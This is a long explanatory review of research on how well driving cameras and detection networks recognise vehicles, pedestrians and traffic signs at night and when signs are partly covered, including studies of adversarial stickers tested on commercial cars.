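Objects look different at night as well as darker. Low beams light a pedestrian's legs and leave the head in shadow. Sodium street lamps turn most colours orange, shadows shift as the car moves, and a car ahead may appear as little more than two red lights. A network trained on daytime pictures has had few examples of any of this to learn from.

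Labelled night images are often scarce. EuroCity Persons, a collection of 47,300 street images from 31 European cities, has far more labelled images taken by day than at night. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of motorway roadworks, has so few labelled pedestrians, buses and motorcycles at night that its night scores exclude all three. The paper warns against comparing those scores with the daytime ones.

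The cleanest measurement of the resulting domain gap comes from Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*. They took BDD100K, a large American set of dashcam images, and drew 27,971 day images and the same number of night images. They trained one copy of a detector on each set and another copy on both sets together, and tested all three on 3,929 other images from each time of day. One of their larger detectors, YOLOv7x, got these mAP scores:

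| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 60.5 | 50.4 |
| Night only | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Both (twice as many) | 60.8 | 57.1 |

The day-trained detector lost 10 points at night. Lack of light can't be the whole reason, because the night-trained detector scored 4.4 points higher on the same dark pictures. Daytime pictures contain more light and less noise, but the night-trained detector scored 51.3 on them, lower than its score in the dark, because they were unfamiliar.

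Training on both sets raised the night score by 6.7 points, about two thirds of the original drop. The larger number of images probably wasn't the main reason, since the same training raised the day score by only 0.4 points. Pavlitska and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight combinations of detector and starting point. Day-trained detectors lost between 7 and 12 points at night, and mixed training recovered between 58% and 94% of that loss. After mixed training, the day and night scores differed by at most 3.7 points.

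### Making night images out of day images

Labelling real night images is expensive, so some researchers make artificial ones. They use an image generator to convert a labelled daytime picture into a night scene, and keep the labels because the pedestrians and signs should still be in the same places. They then train the detector on these converted images. This is quite a strict test of what night images contain, because any gain on real night images must come from the detector reading them better.

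Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, compared training on daytime, real night and artificial night images from BDD100K. They used a stricter scoring rule and smaller images than Pavlitska, so their scores are much lower. On real night images, a detector trained on daytime images scored 13.8 and one trained on real night images scored 17.9. Adding artificial night images to the daytime set raised the score to 17.4, which is 89% of the gain from real ones. For traffic signs, the detector scored 18.6 with daytime training, 23.8 with real night images and 22.0 with the artificial ones added, so better training also helps with signs in the dark.

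Ten other methods of generating night images did less well, and five of them left the detector worse than training without any night images. Li and colleagues attribute this to false objects in the generated images. A generator learns that night scenes contain glowing lights, so it adds tail lights and traffic signals where there were none. These additions are unlabelled, so the detector learns to ignore things that look like real traffic lights. All ten methods lowered the score for traffic lights. The new method has a second network that finds pixels resembling a sign, vehicle or light outside the labelled boxes, and penalises the generator for them. Its traffic light score was still only 8.6, against 11.9 with real night images.

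George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for pedestrians in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, working with the EuroCity Persons dataset. While their generator was learning, a detector checked that it hadn't erased or moved the pedestrians. They measured the miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find, averaged over a range of false alarm rates. At night, the specialised pedestrian detector Pedestron missed 20% after daytime training and 16% after further training on artificial night images. Adding some real night images lowered this to 14%, the same as with the full set of real ones. YOLO26x, a general-purpose detector, improved less, from 19% to 18% with artificial images and 17% with some real ones added, compared with 16% for the full real set.

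After training on night images, the network detected a few more pedestrians in every hundred, again in unchanged images, but still missed about one in seven. Some of those are small or half hidden and would be hard to detect by day as well. For the rest, the images may have captured too little light.

Teacher-student training needs no night labels, and in some versions no night images. A teacher network processes a clean daytime picture while a student gets a degraded copy of it, and the student learns to produce the same internal features as the teacher. To do this, it has to find cues that survive the degradation. *CD-FKD* (2026), trained only on clear daytime images, scored 47.3 mAP on clear nights. It beat an ordinary detector by an average of 11.1 points across clear night, rainy dusk, rainy night and daytime fog. Other versions let the teacher label real night images for the student.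 This saves labeling work, but if the teacher misses a pedestrian, the student is trained to treat that pedestrian as background.

### Brightening the picture

Image enhancement leaves the detector alone and changes the picture. A simple and popular method, Zero-DCE, brightens each pixel along the curve

new brightness = I + αI(1 − I)

where I is the old brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a small network picks the strength α. Take a coat pixel at 0.05 and set α to 1. The result is 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975, nearly twice as bright. After four rounds the pixel reaches 0.56. A wall pixel that started at 0.06 ends at 0.63, so a difference of 0.01 has grown to 0.07.

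A random error of 0.01 has also grown to about 0.07, so the signal-to-noise ratio hasn't changed, even though the picture looks much better to the eye. A pixel that was already pure white stays white, because 1 − I is zero. An enhancer can't add information about the scene that the camera didn't record, but it can make the picture more like those the detector trained on, and it can fill gaps with general knowledge of what cars and people look like. If brightening helps a detector, then either the detector was misreading the dark version or the enhancer guessed the missing details.

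Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, built the best dataset so far for testing this. It has 9,538 pairs of images recorded on a closed 69-acre test field at Chang'an University in China. Each pair shows the same place by day and at night, from positions within 5 cm of each other. A person first drove each route at about 9 mph. The car then retraced it by itself, once in daylight and once in the dark, using lidar and a detailed map to locate itself. Software paired the images, and four people spent five hours each removing pairs that didn't match. Parked cars stayed in place between the two runs, and the team varied the street lights and the parked cars' lamps to create 12 lighting conditions.

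They then gave the night images to a detector, YOLOv11, with and without enhancement. One version had trained only on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. The other had trained further on daytime images from the test field. The scores below are average precision for cars, the only objects with labels:

| Picture given to the detector | General detector | Detector with extra daytime training |
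|---|---|---|
| Untouched night image | 31.6 | 16.6 |
| CLIP-LIT | 30.9 | 18.3 |
| EnlightenGAN | 29.1 | 9.3 |
| LightTheNight | 22.7 | 14.1 |
| Retinexformer | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| LLFormer | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| SNR-Aware | 36.3 | 55.0 |

Five of the six enhancers made the general detector worse, which supports the common objection that enhancement makes images look better to people without helping detectors. On a standard measure of similarity to the real daytime image, Retinexformer's output scored 23.7 decibels and the original night image 6.6, but the detector found far fewer cars in Retinexformer's output. Another method, ControlNet, did best on most measures of how good an image looks by itself, but it matched the actual scene poorly, and Wang and colleagues noticed that it sometimes added things that weren't there.

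The top row of the table is good evidence that the network misreads night images. Extra training on daytime pictures of the same place cut the night score from 31.6 to 16.6. The night images hadn't changed, so the whole 15-point drop came from the change in the network.

SNR-Aware's jump from 16.6 to 55.0 may be weaker evidence than it looks, because SNR-Aware had trained on image pairs from the same drives that supplied the test images. It had already learned what this field and these parked cars look like in daylight, so it may have filled in some details from its training rather than recovering them from the night images. On night images from public roads, in the nuScenes dataset, it raised a camera-only detector's score for locating objects in three dimensions only from 13.4 to 14.8. The study also includes neither a daytime detection score nor a detector trained directly on the field's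 night images, so we can't tell how much of the day-to-night loss the enhancer recovered or whether plain night training would have done better.

DarkDriving's night images are also better than a car would normally capture. The team drove slowly to avoid blur and ran the camera at 6 frames a second at night, instead of the 10 used by day, to allow longer exposures.

### Repainting the night as day

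Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, used a much more complex method than a brightness curve. They adapted a 4-billion-parameter diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures from text, using artificial pairs of images that showed the same scene under harsh and even lighting. They also gave it a written instruction to replace the existing light with neutral, uniform light. The model takes 62 milliseconds per picture, during which a car at 40 mph travels 1.1 m.

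Their first test used ExDark, a collection of 7,363 real low-light photographs of things like bicycles, cats, chairs and people. The researchers relit all the photographs, trained a detector on most of them and tested it on the rest. It scored 87.1 mAP, against 76.6 for the best earlier enhancer and 75.4 for Zero-DCE, and it came first in all 12 categories. Since all the methods started from the same dark photographs, the earlier ones must have failed to recover a good deal of usable information. But the comparison doesn't include a detector trained on the original dark photographs, so it doesn't show how much relighting helps over no enhancement. It also didn't test driving scenes.

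The second test, on computer-generated driving scenes with none at night, went less well. The detector had trained only on clear daytime scenes. Relighting raised its score from 54.4 to 80.7 in fog, but lowered it from 90.5 to 81.0 at sunset and from 90.7 to 81.2 under an overcast sky. In rain it made almost no difference. The losses of 9 or 10 points, which Xu and colleagues describe as slight, are about as large as those Pavlitska's day-trained detectors suffered at night. The relit scores were about 81 in all four conditions, probably because relighting does a fixed amount of damage of its own, which is worth accepting only when the original picture is very bad.

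In the third test, the system drove a simulated car around a racetrack with about 90 traffic cones in its way on each lap. The car hit 22% of the cones by day and 33% at night. Relighting the night images reduced this to 25%, which removed most of the extra collisions. Simple contrast stretching didn't help. These figures are averages over only five laps, which varied a lot, and the daytime result is a weak baseline because the car still hit about a fifth of the cones. Simulated darkness may also be easier to correct than real darkness, because a renderer calculates the brightness of each point, while a real camera has to measure it from a limited number of photons.

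Invented detail is more worrying in relit pictures than in those brightened with a curve. Xu and colleagues found unnatural textures and altered lettering in some of the relit pictures. A model that redraws letters could presumably turn a dim 30 on a speed limit sign into a clear 80. It could also remove a faint pedestrian.

The proposed system would use relighting only when ordinary detection fails. It would switch relighting on when the detector's highest confidence score in the image drops below 0.3, and off again when the score rises above 0.5. In a replay of recorded sunset laps, this rule switched relighting on in only 0.4% of frames. The switch hasn't yet been tested in a moving car, even a simulated one, and the two sets of results for constant relighting at sunset disagree, with 19 collisions per lap in one and 30 in the other. Because the rule depends on the most confident detection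 anywhere in the image, one well-lit parked car scoring 0.9 would keep relighting off even if the detector missed a pedestrian in the shadows beside it.

### Five networks, one picture

Another way to find out whether an image contains enough information to detect an object is to show it to several networks. If one of them finds the object, the information was there. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this at NIST, the American standards agency, in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. Their aim, however, was to use disagreement between networks as a warning of unreliable vision. Five detectors processed the same simulated images as a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. The researchers called the approach safe if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road.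 They tested 972 combinations of weather, sun position and obstruction, then another 1,056 that included harsher conditions.

Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect of all the weather and light settings. In the cases the study describes in detail, darkness did less harm than an obstruction. With an ambulance parked in front of part of the sign in clear daylight, the average reached 0.75 only about 13.5 m from the sign. With a similar obstruction on a rainy night, it reached 0.75 at about 12.5 m. Before that, the average fell from 0.68 to 0.55 as the car got closer, and the five detectors disagreed widely, with at least some finding a sign that others missed in the same dark, wet picture.

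Sun glare also did not lower the average for a sign whose colours and texture the researchers had altered. At the stopping distance, the average was 0.40 both with a low sun straight ahead and under a high, clear sun.

The reverse result is harder to interpret. In a real car at 25 mph, with a person standing in front of the sign, all five detectors had almost zero confidence at the stopping distance of 19 m. The picture may still have contained the information, because all five detectors were trained on COCO and could share the same weakness.

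### The pedestrians that nobody labelled

After good training on night images, the remaining gap between day and night on BDD100K is small, at most 3.7 points. Part of that gap may have nothing to do with light, since the day and night images show different streets with different traffic. The true loss could also be much bigger, because people usually label these datasets by looking at the images. If the camera collects too little light from a pedestrian in black for the annotator to notice them, the pedestrian gets no box, and a detector that misses them isn't penalized.

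Paired images like DarkDriving's offer a way around this, because a daytime picture from the same position shows where everything is. To settle the question, researchers could park a car on an unlit road, with dummies in dark clothing at measured distances out to about 100 m. The camera would take 100 raw frames of each scene, with the short exposure it uses while driving. One detector would get single frames and another would get the average of all 100, which has a tenth of the random noise. Each would first be trained on many night images of the type it would be tested on. The headlights, colours and shadows would be identical, so any difference between the detectors' results would come from the noise alone. Further runs at 40 mph, with and without oncoming headlights, would add the effects of blur and glare.

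None of these studies made that comparison. If the two detectors found the dummy at the same distance, a single frame would already hold enough information, and carmakers could put most of their effort into training. If averaging frames extended the detection distance by 20 m, single frames would contain too little light over that extra distance, and carmakers would need brighter headlights, a more sensitive camera or a different kind of sensor.

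## How much of a sign does a network need to see?

Averaging even a hundred frames cannot recover the part of a sign covered by snow, because that part is hidden in every frame. The network has to identify the sign from what is still visible. How much it needs to see depends mostly on which other signs look similar. It can still recognize a partly covered stop sign by its octagonal outline, but a leaf over less than a tenth of a speed limit sign can make the limit ambiguous. Many networks also perform worse than they could because they were trained only on fully visible signs.

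### What survives a branch, snow, dirt or a sticker

A sign conveys its meaning through its shape, its colours, and a symbol or some text. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) counts 11 shapes of plate. Its American examples are the stop sign (an octagon), the yield sign (a triangle pointing down) and the speed limit sign (a rectangle). In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted more than a million images from around the world into 454 kinds of sign for their benchmark, which works out to about 40 kinds per shape. Stop and yield signs are unusual because few other signs share their shapes. For most other signs, shape and colour narrow down the possibilities, and the symbol or text identifies the sign.

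Snow blown against a sign can whiten the whole face, which hides the colours, symbol and text but leaves the outline of the plate visible. Dirt also tends to dull the face but leave the outline visible. Red usually fades before black, so an old European speed limit sign may have lost most of its red ring while its digits are still sharp. A branch breaks up the outline but leaves parts of the face visible. A sticker hides very little, and its effect depends on whether it covers a blank part of the sign or a digit.

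At night, a sign reflects headlights back toward the car, but a leaf or a splash of mud on it doesn't. The covered patch appears as a dark shape with hard edges on a bright background, and a network can treat those edges as part of the symbol.

### Why a network trained on whole signs fails

During training, a network only has to learn enough to tell the training images apart. If every 30 sign in the training set is complete, one small part of the 3 may be enough to separate it from the other limits, so the network does not have to learn to use the rest. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained 108 networks on artificial images of 24 kinds of sign and found that the networks sometimes relied on only parts of a pictogram. The networks also did poorly on another country's version of a sign they had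 learned, which a human driver would recognise at once.

European-style 30 and 80 speed limit signs are both round with a red ring, and both numbers end in 0, so only the first digit separates them. The right halves of a 3 and an 8 look much the same, but the 3 is open on the left and the 8 is closed. On a sign 60 cm across, with digits 30 cm tall and 15 cm wide, the left half of the first digit takes up about 8% of the face.

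A network adds up the evidence for each kind of sign and converts the totals into scores. With only these two candidates, the score for 30 is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the evidence for 30 minus the evidence for 80. The shape, the ring and the 0 count equally for both and cancel out. Suppose the open left side of a clean 3 makes d equal to 4. The score for 30 is then 0.98. If a leaf hides that side, the evidence disappears, d drops to 0, and both limits score 0.5.

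But if the leaf's edge curves like the left side of an 8, the network may count it as evidence for 80. With d at −1.5, the score for 30 is 0.18 and the score for 80 is 0.82, well above a confidence threshold of 0.5, so the car reads the 30 sign as 80. Snow can cause the opposite mistake by whitening the left side of an 8 so that it looks much like a 3.

If the leaf covers the whole first digit, the scores spread across the possible speed limits instead. In a country with six two-digit limits, each might score about 0.17, which is below the threshold, so the software discards the reading.

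*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) classes reading a 30 as an 80 among the most serious errors. In its experiments, networks often read a 20 as a 70 even when nothing covered the sign. On about 6,300 images, the best single network made 17 of the most serious errors. Three networks voting together made 11, with more weight given to the networks that made fewer dangerous errors.

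### Accuracy against the share hidden

Gunasekaran and Jaiman (2023), in *Now You See Me*, measured the decline in steps, using cars instead of signs. They pasted patches of random coloured dots over photographs and trained networks to identify 177 models of car, a task that depends on small details much as reading a speed limit does. One of their better networks, ResNet-101, got these results:

| Share of the picture hidden | Accuracy after training on whole cars | Accuracy after training with patches of that size |
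|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – |
| 13% | 78% | 86% |
| 23% | 63% | 82% |
| 33% | 46% | 73% |

Hiding a third of the picture roughly halved the accuracy of the network that had trained on whole cars. Training with patches recovered 27 of the 44 percentage points lost. A network trained with 13% of the picture hidden was still 71% accurate when a third was hidden, so the patches didn't have to be the same size in training as in the test. Accuracy on whole cars stayed at about 90% after training with patches.

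### 5,746 photographs of real signs

Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, studied real signs partly covered by real obstacles such as branches and billboards. Volunteers photographed signs in cities, and the team sorted the 5,746 pictures into 26 kinds of sign, separating fully visible signs from partly covered ones. They used the 12 kinds with enough pictures and added images from another public collection.

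YOLO11x, a recent version of a widely used detector, was first trained on 11,000 images of fully visible signs. It correctly identified 95% of visible signs but only 64% of covered ones, and it did worst when more than 50 to 60% of the sign was covered.

The team then made artificial covered signs by drawing squares, stripes and other shapes over pictures of visible ones. After training on these, YOLO11x and a smaller network the team designed identified between 55% and 82% of real covered signs. When the training set included real covered signs, the team's network reached 96%, and VGG16, an older network they adapted to the task, reached 99%.

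Artificial covers worked much better in the car experiment, probably because the training and test patches were of the same type. A network that has learned to ignore squares and stripes may still fail when a branch covers the sign, because leaves don't look much like those patches. This is another domain gap, caused by a difference in covers rather than lighting.

The 99% result doesn't show that a network can read a speed limit with half a digit missing. Only one of the 12 kinds of sign was a speed limit, a 40, so the network never had to tell one limit from another. Any part of a black digit inside a red ring could only be a 40.

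The classes were also small and uneven. Three of the original 26 classes made up just over half of the pictures, and the ten rarest together made up 4%. One class had only a single picture of a visible sign. Each picture had one label, so the task was to classify a sign, not to find it in a street scene. The signs in the volunteers' photographs were probably also much larger and sharper than they would appear to a moving car's camera from a distance.

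Gimaletdinova and colleagues don't state how many covered signs they tested. Two other networks trained on visible signs scored 56.25% and 52.08% on covered ones, which match 27 and 25 correct answers out of 48. If the test used only 48 pictures, chance could shift a score by about 14 points either way. They also don't say whether photographs of the same sign could appear in both training and testing, which would inflate the scores. The 64% and 99% scores come from different networks, and the 99% may include some visible signs. The 31-point drop for YOLO11x is still large, and it agrees with the car results.

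### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and answers questions about it in words. It trains on far more than road signs, so it might fill in a missing part from general knowledge. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with the 2024 model GPT-4o by covering measured portions of 30 British road signs and asking which rule each one stood for.

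The signs were covered in two ways. In one, an opaque rectangle covered a random part of the sign, as a tree or a passing vehicle might. In the other, a rectangle covered the sign from the bottom edge up, as a vehicle directly in front would. The test used seven levels of visibility, four ways of prompting the model and three runs of each, which gave 4,680 answers.

GPT-4o also marked the answers from 0 to 10 against descriptions that two of the researchers had written. As a stricter check, it judged whether each answer meant the same as the description. These shares follow from the counts that Noe and colleagues report:

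| Share of the sign visible | Answers marked above 7 | Answers marked above 7 that also passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 30% | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% |

The share of good answers had halved by the time half of the sign was covered, and almost no answers were good when only 30% was visible. Scores fell more gradually when the sign was covered from the bottom up, because the text and symbols that distinguish these signs tend to be in the upper part. A random rectangle of any size could cover them. The percentage hidden therefore means little without knowing which part of the sign is hidden.

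These marks aren't accuracy rates, and they are low even for uncovered signs. One of the four prompting methods, which split the job into three steps, did much worse than the others and pulled the averages down. The stricter check may also reject too many answers, since one of the researchers re-marked 49 answers and accepted 17 that it had rejected. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o.

When 30% or less of the sign was visible, few answers scored above 7, and more than half of those failed the stricter check. The model still produced plausible rules for signs that were barely visible.

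### Covered signs at night

Researchers have hardly measured what happens when a sign is both dark and partly covered. Mishra and Lone (2025) came close in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*. They collected about 6,000 night images of signs in six districts of India, including signs covered by foliage, other signs or pamphlets. One detector scored 5 mAP on a selection of these images after training on daytime pictures, and 92 mAP after training on an equal mix of day and night pictures.

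That loss is far bigger than the 7 to 12 points Pavlitska and colleagues found, probably in part because the daytime pictures came from a separate collection. When Mishra and Lone first cropped the pictures to just the signs, so that the networks only had to read them, networks trained on daytime pictures got 72% to 84% right, and mixed training raised this to between 89% and 94%.

They give no separate score for covered signs, and two of their labels make it hard to calculate one. Signs that are broken, rusted, vandalised or covered by pamphlets are all labelled "tampered", so a network that predicts this label gets full credit without reading the sign. The annotators labelled about one sign in eight "unknown" because they could not identify it due to an obstruction, blur, glare or small size.

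*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses video from Indian roads, including busy streets at night where vehicles often block the signs. Its dataset contains 62,707 labelled appearances of signs but leaves out any sign below a minimum visibility, which excludes the hardest cases. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has special tests for rare signs, unfamiliar regions and very small images, but none for covered signs.

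In a much larger test, signs were easier to detect at night. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used 221,068 recordings that the chip company Qualcomm made in more than 60 countries. The system, which combines a camera with lidar, missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. Lazar and colleagues suggest that reflective signs stand out in headlights, and that cars drive more slowly at night and so record more frames of each sign. The test covered finding signs but not reading them. The people who checked the recordings may also have overlooked distant signs in the dark, so the true night figure may be higher.

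### Ways to read a covered sign

Training with real covered signs has given the best results so far, but someone has to photograph and label them, and some kinds of sign are rare even when fully visible. More realistic artificial damage might help. For *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), the team trained a network on more than 200 real worn signs to reproduce the look of dirt, scratches and old stickers, then used it to make 105,500 images of 211 kinds of German sign. Images like these should prepare a network for real damage better than squares and stripes do. They are less useful for signs covered by branches, because the trees in these scenes are meant to shade the signs, not block them. The simulation also leaves out the reflective surface that makes signs bright at night.

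Another approach changes how the network combines evidence. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that ordinary networks remain much worse at classifying covered objects than whole ones, even after training with artificial covers. The last stage of an ordinary network uses evidence from the whole picture, including the cover. The paper replaces this stage with a model of where the parts of each kind of object belong. At each position in the picture, the network checks whether the image better fits the expected part or something unrelated in front of it. If something unrelated fits better, the network ignores that position and classifies the object from the visible parts.

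For the 30 sign, this would remove the leaf's false evidence for 80 and bring d back from −1.5 to 0. Both limits would then score 0.5, which is a tie instead of a confident mistake. But no network can get d back to 4 from that picture, because it doesn't show the left side of the digit.

Gimaletdinova and colleagues report that a part-based network for Indian signs, built by Sanyal, Mohapatra and Dash (2024), did better than ordinary networks on partly covered signs. They also describe a method by Mannan and colleagues (2022) that gives priority to the visible parts of a sign and reached a precision of 81% and a recall of 79% on a mixture of visible and covered signs.

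A network can also estimate how much of a sign is hidden, so that the car can ignore readings from badly covered ones. Lazar and colleagues trained one that recognised 92% of covered signs as covered, but it also flagged about a quarter of the clear ones. It was poor at judging how much of a sign was hidden, and correctly graded only 36% of the signs that were 75% hidden. A separate network that judged whether a sign was readable did better, identifying about nine in ten unreadable signs.

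Combining several frames can reveal more of a partly covered sign than any single frame shows. Suppose a branch leaves the important digit visible in 30% of views. The chance that at least one of ten independent views shows it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the car has to travel some distance to collect ten independent views. Combining frames doesn't help when mud covers the digit, because the mud hides it in every frame.

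Gimaletdinova and colleagues describe a method by Luo, Wu and Li (2023) that merged frames from a moving car to rebuild a complete picture of a blocked sign. Lazar and colleagues used tracking for the simpler job of finding signs, in recordings they had chosen for difficult conditions such as frequent blocking. Tracking removed false alarms, raising precision from 66% to 71%, but it found few of the signs that the detector had missed, raising recall only from 73% to 74%.

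The kind of road is also a clue to the speed limit on a partly covered sign. In the example, the misleading leaf made the evidence for 80 about 4.5 times as strong as the evidence for 30. If 30 limits are 50 times as common as 80 limits on streets like this one, the combined odds are 50 to 4.5, or about 11 to 1, in favour of 30, which corrects the mistake.

The same reasoning can hurt when a sign is unusual. Suppose roadworks bring a temporary 30 limit to a fast road where 80 is 50 times as common. A clear 30 sign, with d at 4, gives odds of about 55 to 1 for 30. The context cuts these to 1.1 to 1, and the score for 30 drops from 0.98 to 0.52. A little dirt on the sign would then make the car read 80. A longer paper, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found that reliable detection of covered objects requires a network to represent the object separately from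 its surroundings. Doing this for signs would let engineers give the context less weight when the sign is clear.

### Stickers placed to mislead

Deliberately placed stickers are the worst case, because someone chooses them to mislead the network as much as possible. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, showed that stickers could make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, even though a driver would still recognise it easily. The result is famous but now mainly of historical interest. The network was small, with three main layers and a final one, and it classified pictures of signs without having to find them on a road.

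Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, tested the same type of network with pictures of a single leaf in its most harmful position on the sign. The network misread 10 of the 15 combinations of five signs and three kinds of leaf. It read the yield sign correctly with every leaf and the stop sign with two of the three, but misread the merge and pedestrian crossing signs with all three. Both are diamond-shaped warning signs in the United States, and the network always mistook them for another sign of that kind. It misread the merge sign with about 97% confidence, so a higher confidence threshold would not have helped much.

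Etim and Szefer used only one picture of each sign, but the pattern fits the idea that a distinctive shape protects a sign from being misread. Real leaves rarely land in the worst possible place, so ordinary leaves should cause a much lower failure rate than 10 in 15. The test also used still images, whereas the commercial cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested with stickers read signs from video as they approach them.

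## Does a sign missed in some frames change what the car does?

Missing a sign in some frames often doesn't change what the car does, because many cars store a sign once they have read it, so one good reading can be enough. A car that first detects a sign from 50 m away at 40 mph has nearly three seconds of video before it passes, or about 70 frames at 25 frames a second. But mud over a digit on a speed limit sign spoils all 70 frames. The car then needs a map to find the limit, and maps often lack temporary signs.

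An automated driving system acts directly on the speed limit. Driver assistance usually just displays the limit and warns the driver, though some cars also adjust their cruise control to it.

### How a car keeps hold of a sign

A tracker links a sign's boxes from frame to frame by predicting where the sign will appear next and looking for a new box near that point.

Signs are hard to track because they move faster across the image as the car approaches. A sign 3 m to the side of the car moves ten times as far across the image when the car drives from 20 m to 10 m away as when it drives from 50 m to 40 m away. Many trackers assume a steady speed across the image, so they predict the wrong position. In tests by Lazar and colleagues, two standard trackers found fewer signs than the detector alone, with recall of 68% and 69% compared with 73%. The team's own tracker avoids this loss by also estimating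 the sign's acceleration across the image and how that acceleration changes.

Spatial memorization lasts much longer. Wang and colleagues, who tested stickers on four commercial cars, discovered it by parking each car and showing it a sign for one or three seconds. They then removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the cars still reacted to the missing sign every time. A remembered speed limit appeared on the display when the car was halfway past the spot, about where a new limit takes effect. The fourth car, which detects only stop signs, never reacted to a missing one.

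A car can also keep a speed limit for too long. In Which?'s *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’*, an MG driver describes leaving roadworks, joining the M1 motorway, and driving 40 miles with the car still showing a 40 mph limit.

### Stickers on four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether stickers that hide signs from laboratory networks also work on cars that people can buy. They used four cars from a list of five, but don't say which four: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One of the four read only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs, and one read both, which made five pairings of car and sign.

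The team made stickers with three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team designed each sticker to fool one of two public detectors, YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, and then tested it on the cars. Three methods, two detectors and five pairings gave 30 combinations.

The researchers tested each combination three times on the roof of an empty car park, on sunny afternoons, approaching the sign at 5 mph from about 50 m. They counted a sticker on a stop sign as successful if the car didn't display the sign before passing it, and a sticker on a 25 mph sign as successful if the car didn't display the limit as it went by.

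All four cars read the clean signs every time. The sticker had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for stickers designed on one network and tested on another. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had also used it to fool a commercial car. Here it failed in all ten of its combinations.

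The other two combinations hid the stop sign in all three runs from the car that could read both types of sign. One used RP2, which had a reported success rate of only 18.9%. The same car read the speed limit sign correctly with every sticker.

Spatial memorization can help only after a car has read the sign. It probably helped some of the cars, but it can't explain the whole result, because the car without it resisted all six stop sign stickers and the car that failed had it.

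The tests were also easy for the car in some ways. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m, eight times as long as at 40 mph, so it gets many more chances to read the sign. The light was bright, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. With only three runs, a sticker that worked on half of all approaches would still have a one in eight chance of failing every time. Maps could not have helped the car, because no map would show a sign that had just been put up on a car park roof.

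### Scoring the approach instead of the frame

Laboratories usually report the share of frames in which a sticker hides the sign. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in every frame, but only in the near half of the approach. It scores 50%, but a car with spatial memorization reads the sign in the far half and remembers it, so the sticker doesn't change what the car does.

Wang and colleagues propose two measures that take this into account. They divide the approach into n equal stretches. In stretch i, a sticker hides the real sign in a share hᵢ of the frames, or a poster makes the software detect a false sign in a share aᵢ of them. The measures are

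SysHA = (h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ)^k

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)]^k

where k = d / (n·v·t). Here d is the distance at which the detector can normally start to read the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is how long the car must see a sign to memorize it. The car therefore gets d/(v·t) looks at the sign, or k looks in each stretch. SysHA is the chance that every look misses the real sign. SysAA is the chance that at least one look produces the false one.

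The new measures change the results a lot. Against a network whose details the attacker knew, RP2 hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average, but its SysHA was only 6.6%. It hid the sign in every frame between 25 m and 30 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 m and 10 m, so the car would almost certainly have read it at close range. On the same two measures, SIB scored 87% and 45%, and FTE scored 48% and 5%.

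Memory makes false signs more effective, because the car needs to detect one only once to store it. SIB's false stop sign had a SysAA of 88% on a known network and 64% on unfamiliar ones, while its hiding sticker had a SysHA of only 12% on unfamiliar networks. A leaf could cause the same problem by accident if it briefly made a 30 look like an 80. The outcome would then depend on whether a later reading replaced the stored one, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

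Both formulas treat the looks as independent, and SysHA is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose a sticker hides a sign in 70% of frames over the last 30 m, and the car is doing 30 mph. If the car needs a full second to memorize a sign, it gets about two looks and misses the sign 45% of the time. If it needs 0.05 seconds, it gets about 45 looks, and the formula gives a less than one in a million chance of missing the sign. But the car moves only 67 cm in 0.05 seconds, so neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture. Wang and colleagues averaged over this whole range of memorization times, which probably makes hidden signs seem easier to recover than they are.

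### Ten looks at a covered sign

The earlier example, in which a branch leaves a digit readable in 30% of views, assumed that the car's ten looks were independent. Under that assumption, the car fails to read the digit in all ten looks only about 2.8% of the time.

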